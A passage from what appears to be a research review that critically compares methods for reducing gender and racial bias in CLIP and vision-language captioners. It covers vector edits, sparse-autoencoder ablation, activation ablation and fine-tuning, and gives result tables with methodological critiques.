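They then took 1,600 face photographs whose original captions contained words such as "murder" or "prison", and used CLIP to score the captions for negative sentiment. The average score fell for all seven racial groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 0.161 to 0.095. But the team had chosen these pictures for their bad captions, so almost any change to the vectors might have produced milder ones. A comparison with a random edit would have tested this. The gap also shrank only because all the scores did, and the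 highest group's score stayed about 1.33 times the lowest group's.

### Editing pictures and texts together

CLIP compares an image vector with a text vector, and editing only one of them can make them match less well. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) also found that the two types of vector have different biases. The image vectors linked men with careers and women with family, while the significant biases in the text vectors concerned race and the association between gender and science.

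The method trains a small network to estimate the biased part of each vector and subtracts it. One training goal is to make the biased parts of matching pictures and texts similar, so that the subtraction changes both vectors in a similar way. Another is to make the vectors for paired texts, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", nearly the same after the subtraction.

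Training on FairFace reduced gender MaxSkew from 21.8 to 8.0 on new FairFace pictures, but only from 47.8 to 44.6 on FACET, which has full-body photographs. Like the results for DeAR, this suggests that an edit learned from cropped faces may do little to reduce bias in ordinary photographs.

Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *CABIN*, train a network on general web data, rather than face datasets, to convert CLIP's text vectors into image vectors. They then convert pairs of texts that differ only in a word such as "male" or "female", and use the differences between the resulting vectors to find the directions to remove from image vectors.

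Lian and colleagues need neither training nor labelled pictures. Their method uses a language model to write several versions of a text for each group, and averages their vectors to find the gender direction. It then removes part of what lies along that direction, from both pictures and texts. Their formula for how much to remove works out as

$$\frac{\text{gender component left}}{\text{original gender component}} = \frac{\text{similarity to the original lost}}{\text{similarity lost by full removal}}$$

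A vector of length 1 might have a gender component of 0.6 and a component of 0.8 for everything else. Removing gender completely and rescaling the vector would reduce its cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.8. The formula instead leaves a gender component of 0.24, which is about 40% of the original, and reduces the similarity by 0.08, which is about 40% of the 0.2 that full removal would lose. Both fractions stay near 40% for most vectors, so by design the method leaves much of the gender information in place. It guarantees a limit on lost similarity, but as Lian and colleagues acknowledge, that doesn't guarantee accuracy in any particular task.

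### Training without labels on people

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticises projection and DeAR's residuals for removing gender information even when a text states the gender. An image generator that uses the edited vectors may ignore the word "woman" in a prompt.

SANER starts from ordinary captions and replaces words such as "woman" with "person". It adds a layer after CLIP's text encoder and trains it so that the vector for the neutral caption is no closer to one group than to another. The training also keeps the vector close to the original and preserves its match with pictures. The layer applies only to neutral texts, so a request for "a woman" keeps its meaning. Training needs lists of words for each group but no labels on the people in the pictures.

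### Switching off units

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, try to find the parts of a representation that stand for a group. Their method, DebiasLens, uses a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each position in the list is a unit, and ideally each unit responds to one recognisable thing, such as a beard.

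The autoencoder trains on faces or captions without labels, but An and colleagues need to know which group each pictured person belongs to in order to pick the gender units. For each group, they look for units that are active for at least 90% of that group and less than 90% of every other group, then choose the one with the strongest average activity in that group. By this rule, a "female" unit could be active for 91% of women and 89% of men.

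DebiasLens sets the chosen units to zero, rebuilds the vector as $\hat{v}$ and mixes it with the original $v$:

$$v' = 0.6\,\hat{v} + 0.4\,v$$

An and colleagues compared the result with other methods on FairFace. The table gives gender MaxSkew for four kinds of search, with a dash where they had no score.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unedited | 22.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 33.8 |
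| Prompt array | 11.9 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| Orth-Proj | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| BendVLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | – |
| DebiasLens, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

The paper gives its main result as a 9% to 16% reduction in CLIP's MaxSkew, but these figures appear to be points, not percentages. Averaged over the four kinds of search, the score falls from 27.5 to 18.5 with the image version (about 33%) and to 11.4 with the text version (about 59%). The prompt array helped with adjectives but hardly at all with occupations or activities, so a method that works for one kind of query doesn't reliably work for another.

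The gender units seem to contribute little on the image side. With no mixing, switching them off gave a MaxSkew of 10.5, while switching off random units gave 10.6. The unedited score in a related test was 18.8, so nearly all of the improvement came from rebuilding the vector. The units for age and race contributed more. Switching off the age units reduced age MaxSkew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random units.

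A classifier could still identify gender from 95.2% of the edited image vectors, compared with 95.9% of the originals. DebiasLens therefore changed which pictures a search returned without removing the information a captioner would need to write "woman".

An and colleagues also applied DebiasLens to the image encoders of two VLMs. They asked yes/no questions about people's jobs, traits and skills, and counted how many questions got significantly different rates of "yes" for women and men. The count fell by 40% to 50% in InternVL2. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of such questions fell from 62% to 50%, though for occupations it fell only from 35% to 32.5%. The count doesn't show how large the differences were, and it could also fall if the edit made the answers noisier. On multiple-choice questions about gender that couldn't be answered from the picture, InternVL2 chose the right answer, such as "cannot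 be determined", slightly more often (86.7%, up from 83.8%).

Switching off units in a sparse autoencoder can make a model perform much worse. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP could recognise hair colour for the group on which it did worst. Switching off units lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method, S&P TopK, uses the autoencoder only to find a gender direction and then applies a projection. An adjusted version kept the score at 0.752 but reduced gender MaxSkew only from 29.4 to 26.1.

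### What the edits cost

Lian and colleagues ran several methods on the same searches. The table shows how often the right picture for a caption was among the first five results, along with MaxSkew for gender on Flickr30K and for combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO. Two of the methods, CLIP-clip and SFID, identify the coordinates that reveal most about a person's group. CLIP-clip deletes them, and SFID replaces them with neutral values.

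| Method | Flickr30K: found (%) | Flickr30K: MaxSkew | COCO: found (%) | COCO: MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unedited | 91.0 | 20.3 | 83.8 | 13.4 |
| Orth-Proj | 84.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 13.6 |
| Prompt array | 87.2 | 12.9 | 77.2 | 12.8 |
| SFID | 86.8 | 13.6 | 77.4 | 13.2 |
| CLIP-clip | 87.7 | 11.7 | 76.1 | 9.9 |
| Closed-form method | 90.4 | 11.8 | 81.1 | 10.1 |

The closed-form method kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on Flickr30K and lost 2.7 points on COCO. CLIP-clip reduced skew by about as much as the closed-form method but lost more accuracy. Orth-Proj lost the most accuracy and slightly increased the skew on COCO.

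The other methods were evaluated on different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank them. DeAR reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, from 58.1% to 55.8%. Accuracy on facial expressions fell more, from 43.8% to 39.6%, which would matter for describing people. The joint method by Zhang and colleagues reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. BendVLM recognised hair colour better than unedited CLIP did, even for the group with the lowest accuracy.

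How much DebiasLens reduces a model's performance depends on the mixture. On ten easily recognised kinds of object, the image version reduced CLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5% at the recommended setting, and to 59.1% when it used only the rebuilt vector. With InternVL2, the recommended setting reduced the score on a general test of reasoning from 537 to 478 but barely affected perception.

### Which methods were tested on written descriptions

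A captioner like LLaVA uses only CLIP's patch vectors, so it isn't affected by methods that edit CLIP's text vectors or finished summary vector, such as the prompt array, SANER and DeAR. DebiasLens could change a VLM's captions because An and colleagues insert it between the image encoder and the language model, but they tested its effect only on short answers.

Pang and colleagues compared 11 earlier debiasing studies in a table, and only the study that introduced SFID included captioning. The table omits methods that intervene while a VLM generates its answer, such as Lin and colleagues' BioPro and *GGSS* (2026).

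| Method | What it edits | Labels on pictured people | Tests | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orth-Proj | Text vector | None | Classification, search, image generation | No |
| Prompt array | Input to the text encoder | For training | Classification, search | No |
| DeAR | Image summary vector | For training | Image and video classification, object detection | No |
| BendVLM | Query vector; image summary vector for captions | For the reference set | Classification, search, captions | Yes, with ClipCap |
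| SFID | Selected coordinates of image and text vectors | To find the coordinates | Classification, search, captions, image generation | Yes |
| Joint method | Image and text vectors | For training | Classification, search | No |
| CABIN | Image vector | None | Classification, search | No |
| Closed-form method | Image and text vectors | None | Classification, search, image generation | No |
| SANER | Text vector | None | Search, image generation | No |
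| S&P TopK | Image vector | To find the direction | Classification, search | No |
| DebiasLens | Output of the image or text encoder | To pick the units | Search, yes/no and multiple-choice answers | No |

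## Whether debiased representations produce different descriptions

An edit can change a caption only if it alters something the captioner uses as input. The table shows whether this condition holds for ClipCap, which gives CLIP's summary vector to the language model GPT-2, and for LLaVA, which uses the patch vectors.

| What the edit changes | ClipCap | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder or text vectors | No effect | No effect |
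| The finished summary vector | May change captions | No effect |
| The image encoder's weights | May change captions | May change captions, except in the last layer |
| Vectors inside the language model | May change captions | May change captions |

The last layer is an exception because captioners of this type often skip it. Ramos and colleagues built their captioner with the TinyLLaVA recipe, which uses the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, as does LLaVA-1.5. That would explain why Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues got the same score no matter how much they weakened LLaVA's last vision layer.

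*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) compares debiasing methods on search, classification, image generation and captioning. It tests Prompt-Debias on the first three tasks but not on captioning, because the method works only on text encoders (the case in the first row of the table).

The effect of an edit also depends on whether developers make it before or after training the connector. Suppose an edit shrinks the gender component of every patch vector to 40% of its original size, and developers then train a connector on captions that contain "woman" and "man". The connector can learn to multiply that component by 2.5, which undoes the edit. If the edit comes after training, the connector can't learn to undo it, but the language model receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, so its captions may get worse.

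### Ten captioners built on ten CLIPs

Ramos and colleagues tested whether a more biased CLIP makes a more biased captioner. They started with 29 CLIP models that differed in design and amount of training, and chose ten with similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connector, using the same data each time.

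For the original CLIPs, the team measured MaxSkew and the gap between groups in how often CLIP found the right caption for a picture. For the finished models, they measured gaps in the quality of captions and of answers to questions about pictures, as well as LIC for captions and directional bias amplification for answers. Combining these measures for different attributes gave 28 rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank the ten models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

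None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The highest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished model, and most of the others were weak. The direction of a gap didn't carry over reliably either. For example, a CLIP model that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not consistently produce a finished model that did too.

With only ten models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. If moderate correlations were common, 28 tests would probably have produced a few significant results, although the tests use the same ten models and so aren't independent. The study therefore makes a strong and general link unlikely, but a moderate link between particular measures remains possible.

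A bias that all ten CLIPs share equally could also carry over fully into the captions without producing any correlation. If every CLIP associated kitchens with women equally strongly, and every captioner inherited that association, there would be no differences between models to correlate.

For the same reason, comparing existing CLIPs is a poor substitute for debiasing one. The ten differ in design and training as well as in bias, and debiasing a model might change its bias by more than bias varies among the ten. Ramos and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would build two captioners in the same way, one on an ordinary CLIP and one on a debiased copy.

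Their work on the original CLIPs suggests that the correlations may also be weak because a CLIP's bias score depends on the pictures used to measure it. They sorted 4,614 PHASE pictures into clusters and found five groups that all 29 models kept together. For each group, they ranked the models by bias and compared that ranking with the one for the whole collection.

| Group of pictures | Correlation with overall ranking: gender | Correlation with overall ranking: skin tone |
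|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | – |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this variation may be noise, since groups with as few as 100 pictures were included. Either way, a single bias score for CLIP is a poor guide to how biased it is on a particular kind of picture, so the score is unlikely to predict captions well.

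### Did the models really converge?

Ramos and colleagues argue that the correlations are missing because training removes the differences between CLIPs, since every connector has to produce vectors that the same frozen language model can use. To check this, they calculated the cosine similarity between every two PHASE pictures, which gave one list of similarities per model. They then compared the lists, again by cosine similarity. The average similarity between models was 0.940 for the original CLIPs and 0.994 after the connectors.

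The paper treats this as proof, but lists of positive numbers can score very high on this measure even when they disagree. Suppose one model gives two pairs of pictures similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The models disagree about which pair is more alike, yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{1.44}{1.45} \approx 0.993$$

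The increase to 0.994 may therefore just mean that the connectors make the representations of all pictures more alike. The comparison also covers everything in the pictures at once, so the models could still represent gender differently without affecting the result much. Convergence remains a plausible explanation, but this test only weakly supports it.

### Bias in an unaltered CLIP

When nobody trains anything on top of CLIP, its biases do carry over into its results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied searches with two sizes of CLIP and with BLIP-2. One of their experiments works as follows for pictures of Black women:

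1. For each of 1,000 face pictures, measure whether the model places it closer to 25 positive words or to 25 negative ones.
2. Retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the picture, from about 20,000 of the form "This is the word happy".
3. Average the human ratings of how pleasant the retrieved words are.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 1 and 3 across the pictures.

Across 114 such analyses, covering six groups defined by race and gender, the correlation averaged 0.83. That average includes baseline tests, such as whether pictures of pleasant things retrieve pleasant words. In the four experiments on bias, the averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

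High correlations are expected because steps 1 and 2 both depend on the same cosine similarities. These shared similarities don't guarantee a high correlation, which in one experiment with BLIP-2 was 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men. Still, the result mainly confirms that search results depend on the vectors used.

The findings of Ghate and colleagues and of Ramos and colleagues are compatible. The former compared pictures within one model, while the latter compared models. A captioner also combines CLIP with a trained connector and a language model that has its own tendencies, and either could weaken CLIP's influence or add new bias. CLIP's bias may therefore affect its search results directly but be only one of several influences on a caption.

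### Debiasing before further training

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had already tested whether debiasing survives further training in text-only models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they used a projection to remove a gender subspace from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, varying the projection's strength up to 50 times the standard amount. They then trained the model to identify people's occupations from online biographies.

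The edit reduced the association between pronouns and occupations in the pretrained model but hardly changed the finished classifier. The classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. The team inferred gender from the pronouns in the biographies and removed those pronouns from the text. Across occupations, the gender gaps with the strongest edit correlated at 0.96 with those without any edit. A model with no pretraining ended up with nearly the same pattern, which suggests the classifier could learn it from the biographies alone.

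*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more hopeful results. It found that when a language model was first trained to reduce bias, some of the benefit lasted after ordinary fine-tuning for new tasks, including hate speech detection and occupation prediction. Training may alter a model more thoroughly than a projection does, which could explain the different results. Steed and colleagues see their own findings as broadly consistent with this approach.

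Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, studied this question in LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, which take images as well as text. They hid the gendered words in captions, as in "A [MASK] walking [MASK] dog", and measured how much the pretrained models exaggerated links between gender and other words. The degree of exaggeration did not predict how much the models amplified bias after fine-tuning for particular tasks.

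The team also trained the pretrained models for one more round, gradually replacing words such as "woman" with "person". In most of the models, this narrowed the performance gaps between groups in question answering and image search. So the debiasing had a lasting effect, even though the bias in a pretrained model poorly predicted its later bias. The tests did not include captioning, although BLIP can write captions.

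### SFID, the same edit in search and in captions

Jung and colleagues tested several ways of editing representations on both search and captioning. Their method, SFID, finds the 50 coordinates that a classifier relies on most to predict gender from labelled faces, and replaces them with neutral values averaged from examples where the classifier has low confidence. Deleting the coordinates would not work for ClipCap, because its language model, GPT-2, takes a vector of fixed length.

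In the table, the search column gives MaxSkew multiplied by 100 for the version of CLIP that ClipCap uses. The next two columns give the percentage of ClipCap's captions with the wrong gender and the percentage-point difference between the error rates for women and men. METEOR measures caption quality.

| Edit | Search: MaxSkew | Captions: wrong gender | Captions: gender gap | Captions: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
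| None | 17.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 34.6 |
| DeAR | 13.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 33.9 |
| CLIP-clip | 9.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| SFID | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 32.1 |

SFID cut the skew in search by more than half without noticeably changing gender errors in captions. CLIP-clip also greatly reduced the skew, but the gender gap in its captions grew. The margins of error are wide (about 2 points for the gender gap), so none of the caption results clearly differs from the unedited model's. In BLIP, SFID reduced the error rate from 1.15% to 0.92%, which is also within the margin of error.

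This is the clearest evidence that a better search score doesn't guarantee better captions, though the comparison has some weaknesses. ClipCap already made few gender errors, so there was little to improve. The scoring also counted neutral captions as correct, so changing a correct "woman" to "person" would not affect the score. And in search, SFID can also edit the text vectors, which a captioner doesn't use.

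The captions did change in other ways. Jung and colleagues show one that went from "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water". The edit removed the wetsuit as well as the gender. ClipCap's METEOR score fell by 2.5 points, even though the team gave credit for matching either the original human captions or gender-neutral versions of them, so the neutral words alone are unlikely to explain the fall.

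### BioPro and the photographs it leaves alone

Lin and colleagues designed BioPro to remove gender words only when a photograph doesn't support them. It edits vectors that already combine the picture with the user's request, so the captioner can't bypass the edit. To find the gender directions, the team used 5,000 pairs of generated pictures that differ mainly in the person's gender. They subtracted one picture's vector from the other's in each pair and kept the two main directions along which the differences vary, which BioPro removes by projection.

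Before doing so, it checks how strongly the picture expresses gender. The team found that photographs with clear gender usually have a larger component, positive or negative, along the first direction. BioPro therefore applies the projection only if the size $x$ of this component is below a threshold $\delta$. If the threshold were 5, for example, a snowboarder seen from behind with a component of 3 would get the edit, while a clear portrait with a component of 9 would not. Lin and colleagues set the threshold using labelled COCO photographs:

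$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta'} \left( \int_0^{\delta'} p_{\text{unsure}}(x)\,dx + \lambda \int_{\delta'}^{\infty} p_{\text{clear}}(x)\,dx \right)$$

The first integral is the share of unclear photographs that are edited, and the second is the share of clear ones that are not. By this formula, a larger $\lambda$ should leave more of the clear photographs unedited. In the paper's results, however, a larger $\lambda$ removed more gender words from the descriptions of both kinds, so the formula may not match what the team ran.

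The table gives the percentage of captions with a gender word.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5: unsure | LLaVA-1.5: clear | LLaVA-NeXT: unsure | LLaVA-NeXT: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| SFID | 35.5 | 79.7 | 16.3 | 73.4 |
| BioPro on every photograph | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| BioPro with the threshold | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

BioPro clearly changes written captions, unlike SFID, which had almost no effect in these models. Without the threshold, BioPro's results for LLaVA-1.5 are close to those from simply instructing the model not to assume a gender (21.8% and 61.8%), so the threshold provides most of BioPro's advantage over a prompt in that model.

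Even with the threshold, BioPro is less selective than Lin and colleagues suggest. COCO has about three clear photographs for every unsure one. At that ratio, BioPro removed gender from nearly three captions of clear photographs for every caption of an unsure one in LLaVA-1.5, and from more than seven in LLaVA-NeXT. Their combined score does not reflect this because it weights the two percentages equally. The team did not check whether the removed words were accurate, so some may have been wrong.

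The rest of the caption seems to have stayed mostly the same. METEOR changed by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one example "a young man" on a skateboard became "a person" with the same shirt, hat and ramp. The edit also removed his apparent age, a loss that would barely change an average quality score. The captioning tests covered only gender, in two models from the same family, so they don't show whether BioPro would work for race or in a different kind of VLM.

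### Removing the tendency to mention race

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, edited LLaVA-1.5's activations as it generated text. They averaged its activations when it answered "What is the race of the person in the image" and, separately, when it responded to ordinary requests. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and removed it at every layer of the language model. They also made a direction for body type. Because of how the team found these directions, they may represent the act of naming an attribute more than the attribute itself.

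The model then responded to requests for a detailed description, a story, a character's backstory, a self-description in the pictured person's voice, and five keywords. Mentions of race and body type fell by an average of 57% in GPT-4o's count, and by 62% in a count of two-word phrases that the team had checked by hand. The race direction came from generated pictures but also worked on COCO photographs.

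The edit also changed the probabilities of other words. When the team asked for keywords, "Black" fell the most, by an average of 0.16 percentage points, but "coat", "professional" and "hair" each fell by about 0.09 points, and "he" rose by 0.11.

A larger follow-up, *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), added another model, Llama-3.2-Vision, and two more attributes, gender and age. The table shows the percentage change in how often responses mentioned each attribute after the edit, using both counting methods. The synthetic pictures come from the collection Howard and colleagues used.

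| Attribute and pictures | LLaVA-1.5: GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5: phrases | Llama-3.2: GPT-4o | Llama-3.2: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, synthetic | −80 | −31 | −56 | −58 |
| Race, FACET | −95 | −14 | −82 | −75 |
| Race, COCO | −79 | −27 | −66 | −75 |
| Body type, synthetic | −52 | −72 | −53 | −76 |
| Age, synthetic | −53 | −67 | +3 | +4 |
| Age, FACET | −58 | −70 | −49 | −45 |
| Gender, synthetic | −24 | +35 | −5 | −44 |
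| Gender, FACET | −13 | −36 | +29 | −64 |
| Gender, COCO | −16 | −13 | +6 | −46 |

The edit reduced mentions of race and body type in both models, although the size of the reduction depends heavily on who or what is counting. It was less reliable for age, which Llama mentioned slightly more often after the edit when describing the synthetic pictures. For gender, one count sometimes shows a rise in mentions where the other shows a fall, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that the method worked across all three collections. Gender may be harder to remove because it appears in so many ordinary words, such as "he" and "woman".

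The results combine all five requests, so they don't show whether the edit worked equally well for each. It could have worked well for ordinary descriptions and badly for invented backstories, or the reverse, because the two require very different amounts of guessing.

The follow-up also counted how often responses correctly named the person's occupation, which should not change if the edit affects only the chosen attribute. In LLaVA, removing the race direction reduced correct mentions by 30% with the synthetic pictures and 18% with FACET. In Llama, removing the age direction increased them by 42% with FACET. When asked directly for the occupation, both models did about as well as before, so the edit seems to have changed how often they mentioned the occupation rather than their ability to recognise it.

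Ratzlaff and colleagues report that LLaVA's descriptions were as accurate after the edit as before. GPT-4o judged that 64.3% of the edited model's descriptions matched their COCO photographs, compared with 64.5% for the original model. But a description that leaves out someone's job can still match the photograph, so this check would miss much of the change.

A variant called PARzero needs no example data. It slightly alters a picture's vectors so that words for an attribute become more likely, then uses the resulting change deeper in the model as the direction to remove. In one example, the original answer said that a Black man with a sledgehammer probably lived in a poor country. The PARzero answer described him as a man with dark skin, absorbed in his work, and left out the guess about poverty. In another example, removing the age direction eliminated the mention of an invented old people's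 home, but the new answer stated that the woman was a native of India.

Examples like these can't show whether a method generally makes descriptions of different groups more alike, but the team's test of tone comes closer to showing this. They counted negative responses per 1,000 for each racial group and measured the difference between the highest and lowest groups. In LLaVA, the difference fell from 20 to 14 with the original method and to 11 with PARzero. In Llama, it fell from 41 to 29 with the original method but rose to 49 with PARzero.

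The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise. PARzero also narrowed the difference in LLaVA, but by GPT-4o's count it did not reduce how often LLaVA's descriptions of the same pictures mentioned race. If the improvement is real, it came from other changes to the descriptions.

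## What fine-tuning changes in descriptions of people

Fine-tuning trains a model on new examples and changes its weights, the numbers set during training, so a developer can use it without knowing where in the model a bias is located. The effect depends on what the examples teach. A developer might choose examples to reduce bias, or to teach the model to use neutral wording or refuse. A developer can also fine-tune a captioning model for purposes unrelated to bias, such as writing product descriptions or more detailed captions.

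Suppose that after fine-tuning, a captioner stops writing "woman" for a cook seen from behind. Training may have weakened the model's link between kitchens and women, or it may have only taught the model to write "person". If the link remains, it could reappear when a user asks for a story about the cook or makes the model guess the cook's gender. Testing only the kind of request used in training can't show whether the link remains, so results on new requests and tasks are more informative.

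### Ordinary task data

The most detailed experiments on fine-tuning with ordinary task data used image classifiers, not captioners. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one network to tell women from men in celebrity photographs, which made it very sensitive to gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and compared how often it wrongly reported the attribute for women and for men.

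For seven of the attributes, starting from the gender network made the final classifier no more biased than starting from the others, but it did increase bias for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The old bias was more likely to persist when the new data paired the attribute mostly with one gender, when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new examples. Removing the effect of the starting network took about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The networks were still biased after that, but equally so, because the new data was also imbalanced.

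Changing that imbalance helped a great deal. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky raised this share in the fine-tuning data by using different photographs or giving more weight to some of the existing ones, but did not change the test photographs. In the table, the score is the chance that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them. The gap is the rate at which it wrongly reported eye bags for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

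| Women's share in fine-tuning | Different photographs: score | Different photographs: gap | Reweighted: score | Reweighted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Raising the share to 30% reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The pattern was less regular for COCO photographs, which are more varied, but the best settings still helped. For chairs, raising the share from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 and left the score at 0.84.

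Fine-tuning data can also make up for groups missing from the pretraining data. Wang and Russakovsky tested how well networks recognised household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. They fine-tuned each network on 128 images, a tenth of them from Dollar Street. The correct object was among the top five predictions 8.4% of the time for a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, and 13.1% of the time for one pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection. When they doubled Dollar Street's share of the 128 images, the ImageNet network's accuracy rose to 21.7%.

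A classifier can't avoid the question with a neutral word, so these results reflect a change in how the network used gender, not just in whether it mentioned gender. But the change applies to one label, and the researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned networks would still rely on gender in a different task.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to captioners. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and suggest that an earlier study found more persistent bias because it kept some layers frozen. Developers often freeze a captioner's vision encoder, so bias may persist there too. A captioner also uses thousands of words, and a set of photographs balanced by gender for "apron" may be unbalanced for "tie". That may be why training on equal numbers of women and men hardly helped the captioner that Equalizer started from. However, differences in bias between CLIP models did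 not reliably carry over to the ten captioners that Ramos and colleagues built from them, which fits the idea that new data can outweigh old bias.

Rebalancing has had less success with text. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning a language model on data reweighted to weaken the links between single words and labels. On two datasets, the evidence of bias became weaker but remained very strong. On a third, the fine-tuned models showed no strong evidence of bias with or without reweighting, while models trained from scratch did, so pretraining is not always the source of the bias. These tests of statistical significance measure how clear a bias is, but not how large.

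### Training on examples chosen to reduce bias

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) compares several ways to make a vision-language model treat women and men alike. The researchers showed 22 open models photographs of people and asked whether each person had a certain personality trait or skill, or suited a certain occupation. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers counted a model as biased on a trait if its average probability of "yes" differed significantly between women and men.

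The models associated "moody" and "arrogant" more with men. For most of the occupations with the largest differences, their associations matched the gender makeup of the American workforce. The models seldom chose "unsure", although it was the reasonable answer to nearly all the questions, since a photograph can't show whether someone is moody.

The team then tried five remedies on five of the models. One was to fine-tune all the layers of the language model. Another was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

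$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 128$, the value in this study, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 1.05 million, or 6% as many. LoRA therefore needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and a developer can switch the addition off to get the original model back.

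The third remedy, prompt tuning, learns 20 vectors that go at the start of every prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Pruning deletes the parts of the language model that matter most for the bias and least for general ability. The last remedy adds a written instruction, taken from the study by Howard and colleagues, not to judge people by their appearance.

The table gives averages over the five models. The bias columns show the percentage of traits, skills and occupations with a significant difference between women and men. The last two columns show the percentage change in scores on MMBench and MME, two general tests of ability with images.

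| Remedy | Bias: traits | Bias: skills | Bias: occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – | – |
| Instruction | 80 | 40 | 41 | −11 | −3 |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59 | −57 |
| Pruning 10% | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35 | −17 |
| Pruning 50% | 42 | 28 | 31 | −92 | −51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24 | −17 |
| LoRA | 56 | 22 | 38 | −10 | −14 |

Prompt tuning removed the most bias but badly damaged the models' performance on other tasks. The team recommend full fine-tuning for a strong effect and LoRA for a milder one, which is reasonable given the average figures. However, the results differed greatly between models. In InternVL2-8B, fine-tuning halved the bias on traits and almost eliminated it on skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was the least biased of the five at the start, fine-tuning increased the bias, and full fine-tuning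 increased it more than LoRA did.

The team trained the models on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested them on the other half, with new photographs and reworded questions. The effect therefore carried over to traits the training had not covered. But the questions always had the same three possible answers, and the models never had to write a description.

The training goal also makes it doubtful that the associations themselves became weaker. Apart from the written instruction, all the remedies used this loss:

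$$\left| p(\text{yes}) - 0.5 \right| + \left| p(\text{no}) - 0.5 \right|$$

The loss is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, so the training rewarded choosing between them at random. A confident "yes" gives a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A confident "unsure" makes both probabilities zero, so its loss is also 1. The training therefore penalised "unsure", the most sensible answer, as heavily as a confident stereotype.

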